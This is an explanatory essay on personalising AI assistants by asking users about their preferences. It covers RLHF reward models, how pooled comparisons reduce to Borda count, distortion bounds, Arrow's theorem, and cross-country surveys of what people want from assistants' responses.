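# Why asking individual users about their preferences matters for personalising AI assistants

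## What does it mean to learn one user's preferences by asking?

Personalising an AI assistant means changing its responses to suit the person who uses it. This is needed because two people can send an assistant the same words and want different responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two users who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants clinical detail about the anatomy and evidence-based treatments. The other is a patient without medical training who wants a few plain steps to follow. Neither user states this preference, and an answer written for one would be of little use to the other.

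An assistant that knows nothing more about these two users can either give a generic response or ask what they prefer. A short question about how technical the answer should be, or a choice between two sample answers, would be enough to tell them apart. Researchers call this preference elicitation. They are interested in it largely because the people whose judgements developers use to train an assistant are seldom the people who later use it.

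### How developers train assistants on comparisons

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three standard stages of turning it into an assistant. First, the model learns the question-and-answer format from examples. Then people compare some of its responses, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. Finally, the developers use the second model to train the first.

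OpenAI followed this recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the company hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits to make comparisons for training. A comparison is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt (the text that a user sends). For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses, which produced between six and 36 comparisons. The format is popular because it is simple, as the annotator never has to put a number on how good a response is.

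From these choices the developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, its reward, that predicts how much people will prefer it. To connect rewards with choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

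A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and equal rewards mean an even chance. This chance depends only on the difference, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same chance as rewards of 103 and 102.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen response. If the model gave one response a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose that response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the result is a proxy, not an absolute measure of quality.

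The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant responds to another set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score highly. OpenAI added a penalty for straying far from the earlier version of the model, because training too hard against an approximate score can produce responses that score well but are not good. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, it is still the main method for training style and other preferences that are hard to measure. Developers now get some of the comparisons from other AI models instead of people.

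The reward model $r(x, y)$ has no input for the person who asked. OpenAI told its annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the writer may have intended something else. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement will be carelessness, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators may also disagree. For the question about back pain, an annotator who pictures a therapist asking will choose one response, and one who pictures a patient will choose the other. The reward model then has to fit both choices with one pair of scores.

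Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a personalised reward as $r(x, y, u)$, with the user $u$ as a third argument alongside the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. They define the goal as an assistant whose responses earn the highest expected reward for each user, by that user's own measure. This requires finding out enough about $u$, which is harder than adding it to the notation.

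### Putting the questions to the user

In active elicitation, the system learns a user's preferences by asking a few questions, one at a time. It starts with a guess about what the user may want, usually based on what earlier users wanted. It asks the question that would narrow this guess most, revises the guess based on the answer, and then chooses the next question in the same way. After the last answer, the assistant writes a response that fits the revised guess.

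Suppose the user with the question about back pain sees two short answers and picks the one full of anatomical terms. People who like anatomical terms probably tend to like references to clinical trials too, so asking about references would now add little. The choice doesn't show whether this user wants a week-by-week exercise plan, so the system would do better to ask about that. If the user had picked the plain answer, the next question might have been different, whereas a fixed questionnaire would ask the same questions either way.

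The questions can take several forms. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses comparisons like those annotators make. In its tutoring setting, a student asks something, the system picks two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses between an answer in each style. Bose and colleagues instead have users rate a criterion, such as a conversational tone, from 1 to 5, or say that they have no strong preference. In both cases, language models simulate the users, which makes large experiments cheap but leaves out much of the inconsistency of real people.

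Elicitation matters most at a cold start, when the system knows nothing relevant about the user's preferences. This is usually because the user is new, but Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) observe in *PrefDisco* that privacy rules can have the same effect by making past conversations unavailable. A cold start can also occur with a long-time user when a new task depends on preferences that were not relevant to earlier ones. Years of help with programming may reveal very little about how a person wants to hear about a diagnosis.

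### Why the number of questions is the main constraint

Annotators are paid to make many comparisons. The InstructGPT reward model drew on 33,000 prompts with at least six comparisons each, or about 200,000 comparisons at minimum, and Lambert describes a later open recipe with about a million preference pairs. A user who wants advice about a sore back won't provide nearly that many. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn from on their own, and that methods therefore also use data from people with similar preferences.

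The shortage matters more because users care about different things. In the tasks that Bose and colleagues use, 20 to 30 criteria could be relevant to a response, a user cares about two to four of them on average, and the system may ask five questions. If a user cares about three criteria out of 25, five questions chosen at random would miss all three about half the time. Most of the questions would be about criteria the user doesn't care about, and answering them would waste the user's effort.

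Li and colleagues chose the limit of five questions to reflect how much attention people will realistically give. Their users are also simulated, so the limit is an assumption about people's patience rather than a measurement of it. It has some separate support, because the benefit of further questions levelled off after three to five. When the 21 models they tested could decide how many questions to ask, they averaged 1.42, well below the limit.

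The burden of questioning a user depends on more than the number of questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) assigns each question its own penalty for the mental effort and time it requires of the user. A system should then ask only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the penalty. It can often stop early, because a good decision seldom requires full knowledge of what someone wants. For example, if both candidate treatments for back pain are free, the system doesn't need to ask how the user feels about expense.

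Another drawback of comparisons is that the user has to read two answers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* measures this with strong regret, which adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the best available answer for that user. A pair of poor answers may reveal a good deal about the user's preferences and still serve the user badly.

An assistant can ask a user fewer questions by reusing the answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which studies AI-generated screen designs, tests a brief round of comparisons when a person first arrives, with no new questions for later requests. This works only to the extent that preferences carry over from one request to the next. Li and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who wants precise medical terms while studying for an exam but plain words when facing a medical emergency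 of her own. If most people are like Alice, answers given for one task may help little with the next, and the system faces something close to a cold start each time.

### Preferences and missing facts

Li and colleagues define a user's preferences so that responses can be scored against them. For each relevant attribute of a response, such as the amount of jargon, the user has a value (for example, high or low) and a weight for how much the attribute matters. The weights add up to one. A judge grades the response on each attribute, up to five points, and the weighted sum of the grades measures how well the response fits the user. If a patient puts a weight of 0.7 on plain language and 0.3 on reassurance, a response graded 5 for plain language and 2 for reassurance scores 4.1. Two patients who both like reassurance may still need different answers if one cares about it far more.

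These preferences concern how to answer, but an assistant may also lack facts about the task. How long the pain has lasted, or whether the patient has lost feeling in a leg, can change which treatment is right, so a doctor would need to know it whatever style of explanation the patient liked. MediQ, a benchmark for medical question-asking, tests whether a model detects that such information is missing and asks for it. Bose and colleagues do not study missing facts. In their tasks, the problem to solve is clear, and only how to reason and respond is open.

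Questions about facts and questions about preferences can overlap. A person's lack of medical training is a fact, but it matters here mainly because it predicts how they would like the answer explained, and *PrefDisco* includes expertise among its attributes. The distinction is still useful because an assistant that never asks about the numb leg may give wrong advice, while one that never asks about jargon may give correct advice that the patient cannot follow.

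An assistant can learn a user's preferences in three ways. The user can state them, either in a request or in standing instructions that apply to every conversation. The assistant can infer them from past conversations or behaviour without asking, which is called passive inference. Or it can ask the user. Xie and colleagues cover systems that take stated preferences, systems that infer a persona from a user's choices, and systems that keep memories of earlier exchanges. An assistant can easily combine statements, inference and questions. For example, if a therapist mentions their profession in a request, the assistant can infer a preference for technical detail and then ask about the rest.

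### Origins

Research on which question to ask next predates language models. Boutilier built on a method by Chajewska, Koller and Parr that always asks the single question with the greatest expected value. That method stops asking when no single answer could change the decision, even if two answers together would. Boutilier therefore treated elicitation as a sequential decision problem and planned several questions ahead. Robotics researchers turned to comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate how a robot arm should move and hard to score the movement with a number. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, let people choose between two trajectories, and had the system construct each pair so that the choice would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, this reached the desired reward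 function faster than methods that did not select their questions, and a study with real people followed. Christiano and colleagues applied human comparisons to Atari games in the same year, and from 2019 developers applied the technique to language models, where it grew into RLHF with many annotators and one reward model. Questions for the individual user came to language models when Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write its own questions based on the user's earlier answers and tested the approach in experiments with 388 participants.

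## What is lost when annotators' preferences are averaged?

When annotators disagree, a reward model has to combine their choices into one score per response. If 60% of them prefer the plain answer about back pain and 40% prefer the technical one, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives the plain answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards the plain answer for everyone, including physical therapists.

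Very different groups of annotators can produce the same pooled comparisons, and so the same log-odds of 0.41 in favour of the plain answer. They might all mildly prefer the plain answer and choose it six times out of ten. Or 60% of them might slightly prefer it and always choose it, while the other 40% find it useless and never do.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitted model reproduces the share of comparisons each response wins against each of the others, provided some set of scores can do so. Otherwise, fitting gives the closest match, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared more often. Disagreement among annotators tends to rule out an exact match. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry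 model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model.

### The pooled scores follow Borda count

Which response comes out on top in the closest match? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a precise answer. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that response $a$ wins against response $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average over the set $A$ of all responses:

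$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Borda count (BC) is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The theorem is that the fitted scores $\hat{u}$ put the responses in the same order: $\hat{u}(a) > \hat{u}(b)$ if and only if $BC(a) > BC(b)$.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score. It also assumes that the fitting problem has a solution, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. The annotators don't have to agree, and none of them has to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

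The proof starts from the condition for the best fit, which is that a small change in any one score no longer improves it. Leaving out the small penalty, this gives for every response $a$

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for $a$ if it meets each other response once. The right side is the number of wins that the annotators actually gave it, on average. Fitting therefore matches each response's total wins, but can get its result against a particular rival wrong.

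Adding one half to both sides, for the comparison of $a$ with itself, makes the right side $|A|$ times the Borda count of $a$. The left side becomes $G(\hat{u}(a))$, where $G(t) = \sum_{c \in A} \sigma(t - \hat{u}(c))$. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The penalty only adds another increasing term to $G$.

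Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequences with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins five comparisons with green and two with blue, for a score of 7. Blue wins three comparisons with each of the other colours, for a score of 6, and green wins two in all. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

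A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's and 1.55 higher than green's. It makes the following predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two figures add up to 140% in both columns, as the best fit requires, but the model's figure for red is too high against blue and too low against green.

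Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive because blue beats each of the other colours in a majority vote. They argue that an assistant should return such an option, called a Condorcet winner. But blue is the last choice of the two people who like red, and red is nobody's last choice, so red would be a defensible compromise if the five had to share one colour. Users of an assistant seldom have to share a response. Answering each person separately gives all five their first choice, and nobody has to decide whether Borda count or majority rule is fairer.

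The example also shows that the result can depend on an option that nobody ranks first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. In RLHF, the ranking of two responses can likewise depend on which other responses developers happen to sample. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally common types of user and three responses, in which raising the third response from 2% to 4% of the sample changes which of the other two comes first. They also examined 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For 306 of them, a different way of sampling the answer options could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. This problem persists even with unlimited comparisons.

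Borda count can also favour a response that hardly anyone likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The last third value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it comes first. But its mean value to users is 1, while each of the others has a mean of 1.33. Giving each user their favourite length would raise the mean to 3.

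Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The three people who like blue could make blue win by claiming to prefer green to red. Red's score would fall to 4 and green's would rise to 5, both below blue's 6. A user whose answers shape only their own assistant has no such reason to lie.

Real training differs from the theorem's setting. A reward model is a neural network that generalises across prompts, and annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The assistant also doesn't always give the highest-scoring response, because of the penalty for differing too much from the earlier version. The theorem is best understood as describing the direction in which pooled comparisons push the assistant.

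### When a minority has more at stake

The rankings in the colour example leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. A company trains the chatbot on comparisons made by its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for low-income students. For the low-income customers, that information may determine whether they can afford college.

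Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and gain 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person) when the chatbot leaves the grant out. The other 20% lose 10 units each. Leaving the grant out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model favours it. The change in mean utility is

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$$

The comparisons would be the same whether each low-income student lost 1 unit of utility or 1,000, because students can only choose one response or the other. With these shares, leaving the grant out lowers mean utility whenever each low-income student loses more than 4 units. Mentioning the grant only to students who need it would raise mean utility by 0.8 compared with mentioning it to everyone. For most students, the chatbot could probably tell whether they need it just by asking how they expect to pay for college.

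Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can work out the stakes from pooled comparisons. Suppose everyone values one response at 0. In one population, half the people value a second response at 3 and the other half at −1, so its mean is 1. In another, the values are 1 and −3, so its mean is −1. In both populations the second response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so an algorithm given only these results must treat the two populations alike. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

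Mean utility is a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that counts how strongly people feel also rewards them for exaggerating. But telling one student about the grant doesn't make the other students worse off, so a chatbot that answers them separately doesn't need to weigh one group against the other.

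Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on language models. They used comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had another language model relabel half the data so that a prompt no longer showed which instruction applied. They then tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the model trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. The model trained on both was also less accurate at judging helpfulness than the model trained on helpfulness alone (68.2% against 72.6%).

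The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, and people's own tastes may conflict less sharply. But the experiment shows that a pooled reward model can settle a conflict between aims without anyone having decided how. As a remedy, the researchers trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the failures to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Developers can use a wide range to identify a contentious response, but they can't tell from it which side a given user is on.

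### Distortion

The stakes in the Pell Grant example are invented, so they are little evidence of how large the loss can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) derive general limits in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a policy as a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random, and compare the policy a training method produces with the best policy that treats all users alike. The method's distortion is the best policy's mean utility divided by the learned policy's mean utility, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of the achievable utility.

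In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user prefers response $x$ to response $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably choices follow utility. At a $\beta$ of about 4.6, a user would choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

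$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses, regardless of how many users take part. At a $\beta$ of 4.6, this is 2.34.

Suppose that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others. The remaining 81% get 0.1 from each ordinary response and 0 from the special one. At a $\beta$ of 4.6, the minority chooses the special response 99% of the time, while the majority chooses an ordinary response over it only 61% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it shifts the choice only about four times as far from an even chance. Because the majority is also about four times as large, the two groups' effects cancel out, and every response wins half of its comparisons. The special response has a mean utility of about 0.19 and the others about 0.08, but the comparison data can't be used to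 tell them apart. If there are many responses, a guess will almost certainly miss the special one.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how far the assistant may move from its earlier version, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at a $\beta$ of 4.6. For large $\beta$, it is at least about $\beta$, or roughly twice the minimum. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no upper bound if developers' choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated. A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in comparisons on average. It reaches the minimum in all these settings.

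These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot responses as if it came from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium text respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous comparisons agreed with the users' true mean reward in 89.6% of test cases. This rose to 93.9% with labels that all three types agreed on. The simulated users differed only in the length they preferred, so the result may not apply to disagreements about content.

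Distortion also leaves out part of the loss from a shared assistant, because the benchmark gives everyone the same policy too. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple example. Half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second, and the other half have the opposite preference. Any single policy gives a mean utility of one half. Giving each group its preferred response raises the mean to 1, twice the benchmark.

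They also tested a method that learns a single policy whose responses depend on which known groups a user belongs to. The test used people's ratings of four coffees, and training used one simulated comparison per person. Mean distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that ignored the groups. The improvement depends on group membership revealing something about preferences. Where it reveals nothing, Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion still applies.

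If the comparisons come from one identified person, that limit no longer applies. Gölz and colleagues observe that many comparisons made with the same utilities would reveal those utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice. If a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $p$, reversing the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$u(x) - u(y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a $\beta$ of 4.6, choosing $x$ 61% of the time implies a difference of 0.1, and choosing it 99% of the time implies a difference of 1. In the case above, asking each person repeatedly would therefore reveal the minority's much stronger preference, which single comparisons from many strangers cannot reveal.

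Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must repeat a comparison before options can be ranked by mean utility. For any fixed number of repetitions per person, they construct two populations that give identical results but have opposite mean rankings. The gap in mean utility between the options shrinks exponentially as the number of repetitions grows, so the number needed increases only with the logarithm of one over the gap. Existing datasets often lack even a few repetitions per person. On LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, spread across many different prompts.

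The analysis assumes that a person answers the same question afresh each time. But people remember their earlier answers and may repeat them, in which case the answers show which response they prefer but not how strongly. An assistant that chooses among given responses for one user only needs to know which one that user likes best. The strength of a preference becomes essential when one person's gain must be weighed against another's loss, and giving each person a separate response removes most of these trade-offs.

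### What Arrow's theorem shows

Because Borda count has these faults, developers might want a different voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that the formula developers minimise in training is an implicit rule for combining preferences, so in principle they could change the rule by changing the formula. However, a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what any such rule can achieve.

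Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule must handle every possible combination of individual rankings, and its result must be consistent, so that if $a$ is above $b$ and $b$ is above $c$, then $a$ is above $c$. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy three further conditions together:

- If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the group ranking places $a$ above $b$.
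- The group's order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group ranking.

Borda count violates the condition about pairs, as the colour example shows when green is removed. Majority voting satisfies it but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour an assistant gives all three, two of them would prefer the same other colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing at random in such cases. Each person would then get their first choice a third of the time, whereas an assistant that asked them could give it to them every time.

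Every rule of this kind fails somewhere, so the theorem doesn't show that RLHF combines preferences especially badly, or that the failures are common. An and Du note that guarantees in this field typically concern the worst case and ignore how preferences are distributed in practice. If most people rank the options in similar ways, the combinations that cause trouble may never arise.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. If the strengths of people's preferences are known and comparable, adding up utilities gives a consistent ranking without a dictator. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem of John Harsanyi in support of this approach. Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent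 whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This supports averaging utilities, but RLHF pools comparisons, which do not reveal utilities.

Arrow's theorem concerns a group that needs a single ranking. If each user gets their own response, each is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but only over what their own assistant tells them. That is far less objectionable than one person deciding for everyone. People still need to decide collectively when a response affects others or when all users need the same limits.

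### What averaging does well

Averaging works well when annotators want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing the better of two responses. A single annotator is wrong 27% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent annotators is wrong less than 1% of the time. One user gives too few answers to cancel out a careless choice in this way, so an assistant that relied on them alone would sometimes adapt to a mistake. This is a good reason for a system that asks users questions to keep using other people's comparisons too.

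Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result in favour of pooling. Suppose each person's utility for a response is the response's mean utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, then under a mild condition on that distribution, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the responses by mean utility. The Pell Grant example does not meet these conditions, because the students' deviations all have the same cause and are much larger on one side than the other.

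Even where the result holds, the benefit to users depends on what the deviations represent. The response with the highest mean is best for every user if the deviations are momentary errors, but if they are lasting tastes, it is best only when everyone must be given the same response. For example, if six responses are equally good on average and people's tastes follow independent normal distributions, pooling their ratings correctly shows no difference between the responses. Yet each person's favourite is on average 1.27 standard deviations better for them than a response picked without asking.

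Averaging loses nothing when people agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that identical preferences leave no social conflict to resolve. Agreeing on a favourite is enough. If everyone's favourite is the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, that answer has the highest Borda count, however they rank the alternatives and however much they care. Brodkey and colleagues prove a similar result for groups. When almost all members share a favourite response and the assistant is free to give it, distortion within the group approaches 1, even with one comparison per person.

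Whether a pooled reward model is good enough for a given kind of request therefore depends on how much of the annotators' disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. Anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine this, and Shirali and colleagues prove that standard statistical estimators cannot measure the variation in people's rewards from such data. Researchers can make a rough estimate if they know which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose 60% of choices favour the plain answer. If every annotator picks it 60% of the time, two independent choices by the same person on the same question will match 52% of the time. If instead 60% of annotators always pick it and 40% never do, the two choices will always match.

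## How much do people differ in what they want from an assistant?

Disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste only to the extent that people agree with their own earlier choices more often than they agree with one another. Let $A$ be how often different people agree on a comparison, and $R$ how often one person makes the same choice twice. If each person has a fixed chance of picking a given response and decides afresh each time, the share of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people is

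$$\frac{R - A}{1 - A}$$

When 60% of choices favour the plain answer about back pain, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. If people also repeat their own choices only 52% of the time, none of the variation in choices comes from stable differences between people. If they repeat their choices 68% of the time, one third of the variation comes from such differences, and if they always repeat them, all of it does.

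### Preferences in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of what people want from an assistant's responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers put together 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they used a model to generate responses and selected three by hand, one balanced and two expressing opposite ends of a value dimension. A fourth option was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, translated where necessary, and chose their favourite of the four responses to each.

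The main analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. On each dimension, a traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced choice 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression choice 1. A participant's position was their average score, excluding prompts where they chose the default response.

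In every country most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of this spread is due to chance. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if evenly divided. A person who picked at random among the three selected responses seven times would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a quarter of the time.

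Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. On the selected responses, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. When the models answered in English, almost all of their average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

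The researchers report that the models' English responses align with 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% scored lower than every model on at least one dimension, so using a different model would not help many of the people who want something more traditional. However, the models don't necessarily satisfy 41% of users and disappoint the rest, because someone just below the cut-off may be perfectly happy with a slightly more secular answer.

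### Why the options matter

The narrow range of model responses also limits what developers can learn from comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator and a non-religious one may both pick the warmer response, which would hide the difference in what they want.

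This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose a user's reward for a response $y$ includes a term $w_u f(y)$, where $f(y)$ measures how religious the response is and $w_u$ how much the user likes that. The difference between two responses then includes

$$w_u \left( f(y_1) - f(y_2) \right)$$

If the two responses are equally religious, this term is zero whatever the value of $w_u$, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

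Developers usually generate candidate responses by sampling independently from a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues did this for their everyday prompts, they found that, on average across models, a set of four candidates contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many different words.

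Their remedy is to have one model write all four candidates together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models could evidently write such responses but rarely did so by default.

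To test whether this affects training, the researchers took prompts from an existing dataset, had GPT-4o choose the candidate response that best expressed a target value, and trained models on these choices. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. When a single model had deliberately varied the candidates, the figure rose to about 70–90%. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether the data contain a learnable preference, not whether real users would be more satisfied.

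Asking a user to choose between two of an assistant's ordinary answers may reveal that they like bullet points, but not that they would have wanted a religious answer. The designer of the question therefore has to decide in advance which differences might matter, or have a model propose them.

Zhang and colleagues also used varied candidate responses to collect a separate public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices for the same request.

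### What people say they want

The existing dataset in the training experiment was PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected it from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held about six conversations each, some on any subject, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

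People in the survey largely agreed that an assistant should be factual, well written and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less on whether it should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This suggests that personalisation is more useful for matters of value than for accuracy, although people can mean different things by a broad word such as "factual".

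PRISM also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. A 2026 analysis of these answers found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for most other values. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Asking these users whether they want truthful answers would reveal almost nothing, but asking them to choose between an expert consensus and a set of dissenting views could tell them apart. Participants openly disagreed about whether a model should behave like a human and whether it should have guardrails. They also distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do only on request, which a single comparison can't capture.

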